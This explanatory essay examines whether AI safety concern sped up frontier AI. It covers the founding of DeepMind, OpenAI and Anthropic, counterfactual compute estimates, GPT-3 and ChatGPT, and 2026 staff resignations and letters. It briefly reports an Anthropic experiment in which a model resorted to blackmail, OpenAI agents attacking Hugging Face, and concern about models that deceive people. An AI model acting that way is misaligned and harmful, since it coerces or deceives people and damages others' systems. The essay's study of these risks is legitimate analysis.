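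## Who argues that safety concern sped up AI, and how do the accused answer?

On 3 February 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the tweet, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and helping DeepMind find funding when few respectable people would discuss the subject. He also said Yudkowsky had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. According to a profile in the Indian newspaper DT Next, Altman suggested that Yudkowsky might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize.

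Altman's statement was on its face a compliment, since he was building AGI and expected it to do a great deal of good. But Yudkowsky had almost given up hope that humanity would handle AI responsibly, and *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), an article from that spring, suggests that Altman may have been trolling him. Altman knew firsthand why he had started OpenAI, but he was writing eight years later, perhaps in jest, and he had no part in founding DeepMind. In his blog posts of early 2015 he had credited Nick Bostrom's book, and his first email to Musk about a lab was largely about Google.

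The remark bears on whether safety concern was a cause of the labs' founding, but a 2015 message in which Altman or Musk gave Yudkowsky's arguments as a reason would be much better evidence. The biographer Sebastian Mallaby makes a broader case without relying on Yudkowsky. He told Persuasion, an online magazine, that Legg and Hassabis met at a lecture on safety, that Musk and Altman's early discussions were all about being safer than DeepMind, and that Anthropic's founders then repeated the pattern. He overstates safety's role at OpenAI, whose founders also wrote a lot about beating Google. Still, few people in this argument deny that worry about AI helped start the labs. The dispute is over whether that worry did harm, and the accusers don't agree on who is to blame.

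### The case that nobody is careful enough

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The Decoder quotes its thesis that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The chapter on how the labs approach alignment is titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science", according to the book's supplementary *Resources for Chapter 11*.

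If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a lab's good intentions hardly matter. People who build AGI in the name of safety would do about as much harm as those who build it for money. They would also make the work look more respectable, and their concern about its dangers may persuade others to give them the resources to do it.

Yudkowsky is open to a similar charge. Watkins (2025), in the New Statesman review *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, calls him one of the key figures behind the industry's ideas and notes that he has dramatically changed his mind since the early 2000s. Yudkowsky can answer that he warned in 2008 against rushing to build AI before a less careful project could. But in 2010 he introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel.

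The builders' best reply is that without a careful lab, a careless one would take its place. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, made a version of this argument in the week that Altman returned after his brief dismissal. Achiam (2023) disclosed that he stood to gain financially from OpenAI, and said that he had strongly opposed commercialising its work in 2019. He now judged Altman's record on safety "far from perfect", but better than most alternatives and far better than the next most likely outcomes. This defence claims little, but it is hard to dismiss because critics often compare a lab with an ideal that was not available.

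The two sides disagree mainly about how dangerous AGI is and whether anyone can stop it. Suppose that AGI from a careless lab would end in catastrophe 30% of the time, and AGI from a careful lab 15% of the time. If the careful lab joins the race and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk is 22.5%. If it stays out, the risk is 30%, unless its refusal helps to bring about an international halt, which for simplicity removes the danger. Refusing is the better choice only if it creates more than a 25% chance of a halt:

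30% × (1 − 0.25) = 22.5%

Now suppose that the risks are 99% and 95%. Joining gives an overall risk of 97%, and refusing is better if it creates even a 2.1% chance of a halt:

99% × (1 − 0.021) = 96.9%

The example favours the builders, because it assumes that a careful lab doesn't make its rivals hurry. But it shows how two people who care equally about human survival can disagree completely about Anthropic. Its numbers are close to the real range of opinion. In comments that thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Soares describes experts as divided between those who put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2% to 20% and those who put it above 90%.

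Advocates of a halt also think the builders are too pessimistic about stopping. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that people at the companies generally don't believe a halt is possible, and that they are wrong. He argued that the race could not continue at anything like its present pace if nobody could get enormous numbers of computer chips or the energy to run them (transcript on openparliament.ca).

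The two sides disagree about whether the safety gained makes up for the time lost. It would help to know whether the alignment methods that work on today's models will keep working as models become more capable than their makers. It would also help to know whether governments can find and control large stocks of chips, which they could start to test now.

### The case against the community's own donors and researchers

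Remmelt Ellen, who called Amodei's circle at OpenAI "moderate accelerationists", directs much of his criticism at the people who supported them. He sees a similar pattern at all three labs. The founders talk about their fears about safety, which helps them hire worried engineers and raise their first funding. The company then comes to depend on a technology giant, and its leaders push aside the safety staff they no longer need. The safety community loses faith in those leaders and backs the next group of founders.

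The pattern fits OpenAI and Anthropic better than DeepMind, whose first money came from Thiel. It is also more damaging to the donors than any single bad decision, because later donors could have known how the earlier labs turned out. In 2010 nobody had tried to build AGI safely inside a start-up. By 2021 the safety community had seen Google buy DeepMind and Microsoft become OpenAI's main backer, yet Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and others funded a third lab, Anthropic. Ellen accepts that Anthropic has released its models less recklessly than OpenAI, but he still considers its releases reckless.

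The accused reply that somebody would have built the technology anyway. Moskovitz says much the same about his grant to OpenAI, and Paul Christiano about his training method. Both may be right about their own contributions, but even if every donor and researcher can point to a likely replacement, those replacements might not all have appeared together. An ordinary start-up in 2015 could perhaps have found one researcher of Ilya Sutskever's ability, but it would have struggled to hire a whole team while paying far less than Facebook.

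Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI*, rejects the idea of inevitability more directly. She concludes that no other company, even in Silicon Valley, committed unlimited money to scaling until ChatGPT showed it would pay.

The defenders also need to explain why they would be easy to replace as builders but hard to replace in making AI safer. This is quite plausible for an ordinary engineer. If a worried engineer turns down a job, the next applicant will write much the same code but may never raise an objection or look for dangerous behaviour. It is less plausible for leaders. Amodei chose the size of GPT-3 when many colleagues doubted him, so his replacement might well have chosen a smaller model.

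This dispute is about whether the labs made frontier AI arrive sooner. Good evidence would include what Google and other companies were planning before ChatGPT, and how many early recruits would have joined a lab with no stated concern for safety.

### Is the fear a sales pitch?

Critics from the AI ethics camp, and some journalists, focus less on who introduced whom than on talk of catastrophe, which they think is itself a source of money and power. They argue that a company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and that it can excuse a good deal of secrecy and haste by claiming to protect humanity. Hao writes that Anthropic's founders built a mythology about why they were the better stewards, while pursuing scale and keeping secrets much as OpenAI did.

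Some of these critics do not expect superintelligence. Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* argued in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create it. If he is right, the labs could still have done harm by hurrying, but the safety community has much less reason to fear having too little time to learn how to control AGI. This group can also claim to have seen risks early. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper about the risks of ever-larger language models, at about the time OpenAI's safety staff were celebrating GPT-3.

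Critics make two accusations that are easy to confuse. Some say the companies do not believe their own warnings. Others say the warnings, sincere or not, help sell AI and justify building it.

In his October 2026 essay, Alexander replies to the charge of insincerity. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more. He also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for deep learning with Yann LeCun. Both warn of catastrophe, and neither works for an AI company. LeCun, who runs one, says he isn't worried. Alexander adds that the leaders who warn of extinction now were doing so before they had anything to sell, citing Amodei's 2013 debate with Yudkowsky as one example.

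This is strong evidence that the fear is real, but it doesn't rebut the charge of acceleration, since sincere people can speed up a dangerous technology as much as cynical ones. If anything, it makes part of the charge easier to prove, because founders who feared AGI years before they started their companies are more likely to have started them out of that fear.

Two documents complicate the picture, though neither shows that the fear is false. One concerns a well-known experiment in which an Anthropic model resorted to blackmail. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". A sceptic will call this staged publicity, while a supporter will say that anyone explaining an unfamiliar risk does the same. Both descriptions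 are fair, so the important question is whether the researchers were open about how artificial the test was.

The other document is an email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, which became public in Musk's lawsuit. He wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before the start-up Stability or anyone else did. In the passage that Willison reproduces, Altman says this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Fear of a race could explain why he wanted fewer competitors, but so could ordinary business interest, and he does not mention safety in the passage.

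The second accusation, that fear sells, is much harder to refute. A good cause helped OpenAI's founders recruit in 2015. But fear is clearly not necessary to fund AI now. Meta has no trouble paying for it, even though Mark Zuckerberg complained in July 2026 that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. If warnings brought in extra money, they probably did so in the early years. The best evidence on this would be the pitches that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic made to their first investors, and those investors' notes.

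### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI, and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune.

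Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. He wrote that many staff at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while staff at Anthropic had, but were racing because they believed that no rival would act as responsibly. In passages quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he calls this a "hubristic gamble" and says that senior people express more fear in private than they do to the press.

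He was therefore accusing Anthropic of a mistake that follows from its founders' reasons for leaving OpenAI. An employee who believes his lab is the most careful can accept developing AI at almost any speed, as long as other labs would go faster.

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, said Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. The article also reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, and that companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Amodei then said he agreed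 with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him.

Coxon gave up shares that were probably worth millions, which makes him hard to accuse of marketing. Alex Turner left DeepMind on principle the same year, but over a military contract. Coxon's evidence is most relevant to whether the safety gained makes up for the time lost. If the head of alignment science at the lab founded for safety says it has no plan for superintelligence, the labs have not yet made the discovery that would most clearly justify founding them. Hubinger stayed, presumably because he thinks the work is still worth doing. A convincing alignment method, tested by outsiders on models that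 can deceive people, would be strong evidence that he is right.

Coxon said less about whether the labs should have been founded. He described working in a race that had started years before he joined, and he was optimistic that labs could still coordinate. He thought the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American labs more likely, but that preventing a global race might require something as drastic as a temporary ban on improving models.

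### What did people gain by staying inside?

Defenders of the labs say that people who worry about AI can study the most capable models, warn the public with authority, and influence policy much better from inside the labs than from outside. Studying the models from inside has produced real research, though outsiders could do much more of it if the labs gave them access. The best evidence for the claims about public warnings and policy is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that employees of the leading companies published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

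The signatories warned that AI research might soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for deliberately pacing AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

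akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list from the first day, counts 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous. By September there were more than 1,300. They included Amodei, four other founders of Anthropic, Pachocki, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, and Meta's chief scientist. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. An early count, which thezvi reproduces, compares the signatories with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn.

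| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind and Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

LinkedIn is only a rough guide to company size, but the differences are large. Worried people seem to have gathered at Anthropic, though signing was also easier where the chief executive had signed. It seems that founding a safety-minded lab can concentrate influence in one place. By these figures, many of the most worried people in the industry also work at a company that is racing to build AI.

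The letter supports the case for working inside the labs, because politicians and journalists cannot easily dismiss people who see the newest models first. In 2023, Anthropic and the other labs that Tallinn had backed did not sign the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause. Three years later, two leading companies endorsed a request for the means to slow down. But the signatories asked the government to act and gave up nothing themselves. Soares called the statement decent by the standards of 2024 but still "softpedaling". He wrote that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately.

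Coxon's resignation may have attracted more attention than a thousand signatures. Politicians from both parties called for investigations afterward, according to a New York Times report republished by The Irish Times. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues. By then, staff at several labs were urging executives to pause, and some had formed a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to hold companies to their promises. Pamela Mishkin, who had left OpenAI, told people wondering whether to leave that they should also consider how to use their influence if they stayed.

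Coxon's case supports both sides. He probably had more effect by leaving than he could have had by staying, but people listened to him because he had worked at both labs. Hinton and Bengio were already giving similar warnings from outside.

The letter is relevant to whether the safety gained makes up for the time lost, but it is too soon to know how much it will matter. It will matter a lot if governments build the tools and companies accept limits that cost them money, but if nothing follows, it will show only that the signatories were afraid.

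### The charge that the same people are slowing AI down

In the autumn of 2026 the safety community also faced the opposite accusation. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation for the student newspaper The Stanford Review, Wang (2026) alleges that effective altruists used the Hugging Face attack, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation to win support for a government-imposed slowdown. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, and Wang traces their leaders and donors to effective altruism.

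Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, urged OpenAI's executives in 2017 to build a coalition against a catastrophic arms race. Wang presents Hedley's connections as signs of a premeditated campaign. Hedley's earlier work at OpenAI suggests a simpler explanation, which is that he has wanted labs to cooperate for nine years and has now found more than a thousand people who agree.

Some of Wang's evidence is weak. He notes that Hedley was a director of Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable fund, but Hedley was a director from 2024 to 2025, after FTX had collapsed. Wang also says that 1,300 employees signed "from each" of the frontier labs, but that was roughly the total. He says they called on the government to slow development, but they in fact asked for the tools to do so. He is right that the campaign drew on a small network of donors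 and friends. However, the signatories had disclosed the nonprofits' support, and people who share an unusual fear are likely to know each other.

The two accusations can both be true because they concern different periods. The network may have helped start the race and may now be trying to slow it. If it succeeds, the delay will count in its favour in any comparison of the safety gained with the time lost. Longer gaps between frontier models, or outside confirmation that companies had postponed training runs, would be evidence of success. Amodei fits both accusations better than anyone else. Before GPT-3, he urged OpenAI to scale its language models as fast as possible, and in July 2026 he signed the letter.

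## Would frontier AI have come as soon without these labs?

Nobody can observe a world without DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so every answer to this question is partly a guess. Published estimates of how much sooner AI came range from a few days to several years, partly because some are for the effect of one researcher or product and others are for a whole company.

The charge that the AI safety community accelerated AI holds only if worry about AI was a real cause of a lab's founding and that lab made frontier AI arrive sooner.

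The expected acceleration from a lab is the probability that nobody would have founded it without the fear of AI, multiplied by the delay its absence would have caused. Suppose there is a 60% chance that nobody would have founded OpenAI without that fear, and that its absence would have delayed the field by a year. The expected acceleration due to the fear is then 0.6 × 12, or about seven months. It is fairly safe to assume that OpenAI and Anthropic would not have been founded without the fear. The case is weaker for DeepMind, since Hassabis had wanted to build AI since his teens, and Peter Thiel's investment probably brought the company forward by about two years rather than making it possible.

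A lab can bring AI sooner by attracting money that would have gone to something other than AI, or by giving talented researchers more computing power and freedom than they would have had elsewhere. It can also prove that a method works, which saves others the risk of trying it. It can draw public attention, which brings in more investors and recruits, and it can make its rivals hurry. A lab's effect through money and talent is the easiest to overestimate. If Ilya Sutskever had not left for OpenAI, for example, he would probably have gone on doing research at Google.

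### Turning faster growth into time

A simple calculation shows how much time faster growth saves. "Effective compute" is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms that get more out of the same chips. Suppose that it grew by a factor of g₁ a year for T years because the labs existed, and would otherwise have grown by a smaller factor, g₀. After T years it has multiplied by g₁^T. At the slower rate, the field would have needed T × ln g₁ / ln g₀ years to get that far. The difference is the time gained:

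Time gained = T × (ln g₁ / ln g₀ − 1)

If growth was fivefold a year instead of fourfold for three years, the gain is 3 × (1.609 / 1.386 − 1) = 0.48 years. These inputs are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. The table gives the months gained when actual growth is fivefold a year.

| Growth without the labs | Over 1 year | Over 3 years | Over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times a year | 1 month | 3 months | 4 months |
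| 4 times a year | 2 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| 3 times a year | 6 months | 17 months | 28 months |
| 2 times a year | 16 months | 48 months | 79 months |

Even the actual growth rate is uncertain. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power used in AI, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Nobody can measure what the rate would have been without the labs. If it had been fourfold, three years of growth at the actual rate would have put training compute between zero and ten and a half months ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

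Epoch AI's figure covers computing power but not improvements in algorithms. If better algorithms triple effective compute every year whether or not the labs exist, effective compute grows 15-fold a year with the labs and 12-fold without them. The time gained over three years then falls from six months to about three. A lab therefore saves less time by buying more chips when the rest of the field is advancing quickly in other ways.

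Sometimes a lab jumps ahead by training a single model with far more compute than the trend would suggest. If it uses k times as much, the lab is ahead of schedule by ln k / ln g years, where g is the factor by which compute normally grows each year. If compute grows fivefold a year, a model trained with ten times the trend's compute is about 17 months early. The field as a whole gains that much time only if others can and do build on the result.

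Slower progress later may also offset some of the months the field gained early on. If Christiano's overhang argument in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* is right, a field that has already scaled up has less room to speed up.

### What the rest of the field was doing

Much of the progress behind today's models happened without the safety community. Geoffrey Hinton's 2012 image-recognition network, trained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet, came from a university. Google already had a neural-network team, Google Brain, which trained a network to recognise cats in YouTube videos that year. Metz and colleagues report that Google and Facebook were both trying to buy DeepMind by the end of 2012. Large companies had started paying heavily for AI researchers three years before OpenAI was founded.

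Google's researchers also invented the transformer in 2017, while trying to improve machine translation. In January 2020, four months before OpenAI published GPT-3, Google described Meena, a chatbot trained with roughly a third as much computing power as GPT-3. In May 2021 Google announced a better chatbot, LaMDA, but did not open it to the general public, largely because it worried about the chatbot's accuracy and the company's reputation. Two of LaMDA's developers, tired of waiting, left to found a start-up, Character.AI, which opened its own chatbot to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT.

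Other companies could easily have afforded to copy OpenAI. The computing power for a model like GPT-3 cost between $1 million and $10 million, a lot for a university but very little for Google. If OpenAI made a difference in 2020, it must have been because it was willing to try something that richer companies could have done but hadn't.

Data on training compute give some support to the view that the field would have advanced anyway. If the safety-minded labs had sharply accelerated AI, one might expect the training compute of the largest models to have grown faster after the labs appeared. Epoch AI instead found that growth slowed to about 4.2 times a year after 2018 (with a 90% range of 3.6 to 4.9), though the change could have come at any time between late 2016 and the summer of 2019. An Epoch AI analysis of what drives the growth in compute also gave much the same results whether it started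 in 2017, 2018 or 2019.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The labs trained many of the models from which Epoch AI calculates the trend, so there is no separate group of companies to compare them with. Growth might have slowed much more without the labs. For the 2018 result, Epoch AI also left out two DeepMind systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, as outliers. That is reasonable when looking for a general trend, but they are the clearest case of a safety-minded lab using far more computing power than anybody else.

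The totals also don't show what people used the computers for. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned to play only Go. If the labs mattered mainly because they persuaded the field to use its computing power for language models, capabilities could have arrived years early even though the curve stayed smooth.

### DeepMind's games, and Legg's own answer

DeepMind's first famous result was a system that learned to play old Atari games such as Space Invaders and Breakout. Larry Page saw a demonstration and wanted to buy the company. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players while 200 million people watched online. Metz and colleagues write that most researchers had expected such a win to take another ten years.

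DeepMind may have brought AI forward by ten years at the board game Go, but it did not do so for the field as a whole. Its victory at Go showed investors and governments that neural networks could do more than label photographs. However, the systems that now lead the field grew out of language models, and DeepMind was slow to see their importance. Its researchers looked down on OpenAI's approach as brute force, according to Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, and the company fell behind for a while after 2019.

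In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a 2023 podcast interview, Patel asked Legg where AI would have been without DeepMind, and suggested that people who went into the business for the sake of safety may have mostly accelerated capabilities. Legg partly agreed, saying "I think we have accelerated capabilities," but he found the counterfactual difficult to judge. He noted that ImageNet, which had attracted a great deal of investment, was not DeepMind's work, though AlphaGo was, and it "changed some people's minds". He also said DeepMind could take on bigger projects than most academic groups.

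He concluded, "Maybe we've sped things up a bit," but thought much of the progress would have happened before long anyway. He said good ideas often occur to several people at around the same time, so a researcher who is about to publish finds that somebody else has nearly the same result.

Legg has an obvious interest in giving a modest answer, but simultaneous discovery is common in science, and his reason for believing in it long predates DeepMind. He told Patel that around 2001, after reading a book by Ray Kurzweil, he formed his view of when AGI would arrive. He expected computing power and data to grow exponentially for decades, which would make algorithms that could use them more and more valuable, so somebody would find those algorithms. He also expected that in the 2020s researchers would be able to train a model on more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, as they now can.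 If general trends decide the date, no single lab matters very much. But one good forecast is weak evidence for this, especially since Legg spent the next two decades helping to make it come true.

Patel also asked whether DeepMind had done more for safety or for capabilities, and Legg said he didn't know. DeepMind's first safety researcher, hired in about 2013, agreed to work on safety only part-time because he feared that giving up capabilities research would damage his career. Legg hoped that having a safety group at an AGI company had made the subject more respectable.

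DeepMind probably had its largest effect on the date of frontier AI indirectly, by alarming Elon Musk and Sam Altman. They would have been less afraid of Google winning if it had not owned the only lab that openly aimed at AGI. Altman's first email about a new lab depended on that fear. So any estimate of DeepMind's effect has to include part of OpenAI's.

### How early was GPT-3?

GPT-3 is the best-studied case. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* measured how quickly other companies caught up, in a set of case studies by Ben Cottier for Rethink Priorities, a research group close to effective altruism. DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Meta took 23 months to produce a model as good as GPT-3 that outside researchers could download.

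DeepMind had trained Gopher only seven months after GPT-3, but did not announce it for another year. Naver, in South Korea, was the first company outside OpenAI to announce a comparable model, a year after GPT-3. Cottier reasons that a year was more than enough time to build such a model from scratch, so most of these projects probably began after their developers had seen GPT-3.

Cottier also estimated when experts would have expected a model of GPT-3's size if OpenAI had not built one. He used three methods and gave each a weight.

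| Method | How early GPT-3 was | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the average trend in training compute | 25 months | 30% |
| Extend the upper edge of the trend, since some models are always well above average | 2 months | 50% |
| Ask a researcher who had trained large language models | 12 months | 20% |

The weighted average is:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

He gave a 90% range of 5 to 17 months. The range should probably be wider, as he acknowledges, because the method given half the weight relies on a rough visual reading of a chart, and the third relies on one person's passing remark. But all three results have the same sign, and his explanation, that OpenAI was more willing than others to pay for the computing power and do the engineering, is plausible.

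GPT-3's effect on other companies' timing matters more. Cottier's best guess is that it brought forward work on large language models at Google and DeepMind by six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. He had no inside knowledge of either company's plans and relied partly on comments from three researchers. One thought other labs had moved about a year sooner because of GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving, who had left OpenAI for DeepMind, said it gave DeepMind's effort an organisational push. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising. She was sure that somebody would have reached the same scale, and that Google could have done so first, but she didn't know whether Google would have made it a priority.

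Irving told Cottier that people at DeepMind started scaling up language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, because they wanted to use them for alignment research. DeepMind's project therefore began before GPT-3 was public, which suggests that OpenAI was not far ahead of everyone. But DeepMind's project began with a safety researcher from OpenAI, so without the safety community, both labs' projects might have started later.

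The same difficulty comes up in the argument over learning from human feedback. Christiano's defence is that somebody else would have developed the method. The comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* use the example of John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT and who would supposedly have done something equally good. A critic replied that Schulman was himself motivated by safety. The critic wanted an example of a company with no connection to Christiano's circle that had set up its own team for such work, and could not think of one. One commenter, apparently Christiano, thought a better argument against him was that safety-minded people had helped to train large language models.

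OpenAI held GPT-3 back a little. Cottier estimates that OpenAI finished training the model in about October 2019 and could have published the paper four months sooner than it did. An employee later said that the company had delayed the paper partly out of concern about AGI, though he thought a few months hardly counted. Throughout the delay, the staff worried that a competitor would publish first. They also made the paper dull on purpose, and for weeks few people outside the field noticed it. OpenAI then undid most of the benefit of this discretion by selling access to the model. Interest rose sharply only in July 2020, when people who had been given access began posting examples on Twitter of GPT-3 writing working computer code.

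Karen Hao's reporting suggests that other teams would have found the money harder to get than the knowledge. A Chinese AI researcher told her that no team in China, however talented, could have raised $1 billion for a technology without explaining exactly what it would be good for. OpenAI could, because its backers believed in AGI before the company had a product. Google already had the money, but someone had to persuade its managers to spend it. Six months to a year seems a reasonable estimate of how much later a model like GPT-3 would have arrived without OpenAI. The delay could have been longer if Irving's project at DeepMind would not have happened either.

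### ChatGPT and the rush that followed

ChatGPT made companies more willing to release models they already had. Google hurriedly released its own chatbot, Bard, built on LaMDA. Three months after ChatGPT appeared, Google's share price was down 11%. Two months later, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime." In Mallaby's account, the AI companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models, but their reasons for moving gradually no longer held once consumers took to ChatGPT.

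The rush reached the chip factories. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that companies added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, compared with about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If 2023 would otherwise have been like the later years, the formula gives:

1 × (ln 6 / ln 2.5 − 1) = 0.96 years

So chip sales reached their new level almost a year sooner than they would have at the slower rate. This large effect is the best sign in the data that OpenAI's products changed the course of the industry. However, Nvidia released a much better chip, the H100, at about the same time, which would have led to some of the sales anyway. Companies also used many of the new chips to serve customers rather than to train frontier models. Epoch AI describes the growth in compute used to train frontier models with a single rate from 2020 onwards.

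Christiano thinks the release of ChatGPT mattered much less than this suggests. He argues that people had not noticed how good language models had become and were bound to notice soon, probably when GPT-4 came out. The timing supports him. Altman and Brockman showed GPT-4 to Bill Gates in August 2022, when it got 59 of 60 questions right on an advanced biology test, and Microsoft was adding the technology to its search engine by October. GPT-4 became public in March 2023, so if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, people would have noticed how good language models were three or four months later at most.

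This is a good argument about the release of ChatGPT, but it does not defend OpenAI, which also made GPT-4. Without the company, neither would have existed, and the public would have had to wait for Google to become less cautious or for a start-up such as Character.AI to become as popular as ChatGPT.

The critic estimated ChatGPT's effect at $10 billion, an increase of 2% to 5% on the $200 billion to $500 billion the critic assumed would be invested in AI in 2023. The commenter, apparently Christiano, thought an increase of this size might bring AGI forward by a week or two if it lasted, and by less than a week if it lasted only one year. His estimate of one to four weeks for the whole release allows for other effects. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, arguing that money that goes directly towards AGI should count for three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, and that ChatGPT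 had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race.

Another reader thought the investment totals were far too high, because if four technology companies invested $50 billion each, each would have to employ about 55,000 more people. He suggested $50 billion for all the major companies together. The same $10 billion would then be a 20% increase, and the effect on AGI could be several times larger. All these guesses date from early 2023, before anyone knew how big the boom would be.

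The two men also disagreed about history in general. Christiano said he tends to think fundamentals matter more, while his critic thinks events are more random. He complained that if people credited every event with as much influence as the critic gave ChatGPT, the effects would add up to far more than the total variation in AI investment. He later conceded that the effects don't add up quite so simply. Independent causes partly cancel out, so a hundred causes worth $10 billion each would typically move the total by $100 billion, not $1 trillion, and each can matter a good deal without any being decisive.

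Christiano's estimate that his own work sped up AI by only a few days follows from the same view. He guessed that he was among the hundred people who did most to speed up AI between 2017 and 2020, but not among the top ten, and that he accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent. Over four years, 0.3% comes to about four days. That is believable for one researcher among thousands, but it is weak evidence about the effect of OpenAI as a whole, which brought together many of the top hundred and gave them computers.

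### Anthropic as a third competitor

Anthropic is unusual because its founders were already building frontier models at OpenAI. If they hadn't left, most of them would presumably have continued. Founding Anthropic therefore split one strong team into two without adding new talent to the field, and the split may even have slowed OpenAI down at first. Anthropic did add money from new investors and, above all, competitive pressure.

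Anthropic seems to have put competitive pressure on OpenAI before it had a product. Mallaby reports that OpenAI released ChatGPT rather hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar chatbot. Anthropic was keeping its chatbot private. If the rumour had this effect, Anthropic's restraint didn't slow OpenAI down, because OpenAI didn't know about it.

In an online discussion in 2023, one critic guessed that Anthropic had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months, mostly because OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner than it would have without a competitor. He added that Anthropic had just introduced a model that could read about 75,000 words at once, far more than OpenAI's could, and that OpenAI would have to respond with something impressive. Google had not yet released anything comparable, so he thought OpenAI had no other competitor to worry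 about.

A defender of careful labs replied that releasing a product some months early does not show that transformative AI will arrive that much earlier. He said that research continued at the same pace while OpenAI decided when to release ChatGPT, and that the main companies already had all the money they could use in the few months between ChatGPT and GPT-4. He also pointed out that politicians noticed AI sooner because of ChatGPT. If regulation eventually slows the field, an early release could make up for some of the time lost.

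The critic answered that the effects of early releases compound, because they attract investment and talent that lead to further releases, and AI can then speed up AI research. That is possible, but if every later step comes three months earlier, it is hard to see why the total shift would be more than three months. The total would be larger only if the growth rate also rose, as it apparently did for chips in 2023.

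The defender admitted that in mid-2022 he had worried about this kind of acceleration. By the time he recommended careful labs in 2023, ChatGPT had already started the rush, and one more competitor made less difference. That argument is fair for people who joined or funded Anthropic after the rush began. But its founders and first investors acted in 2021 and 2022, when OpenAI had few serious competitors and a new one mattered more.

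An estimate that Anthropic sped up frontier AI by three to five months is near the top of what the evidence supports for the period up to 2023. Its influence has probably grown since then, because it now competes for first place and its rivals respond to its releases. But even without Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies would still be competing with OpenAI.

### If none of the three had existed

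The separate estimates cannot simply be added up. Some are about when a model appeared, some about when rivals responded, and others about when AGI will arrive. They also overlap, since each lab helped bring about the next. Judging whether the safety community accelerated AI therefore requires imagining a world with none of the three labs.

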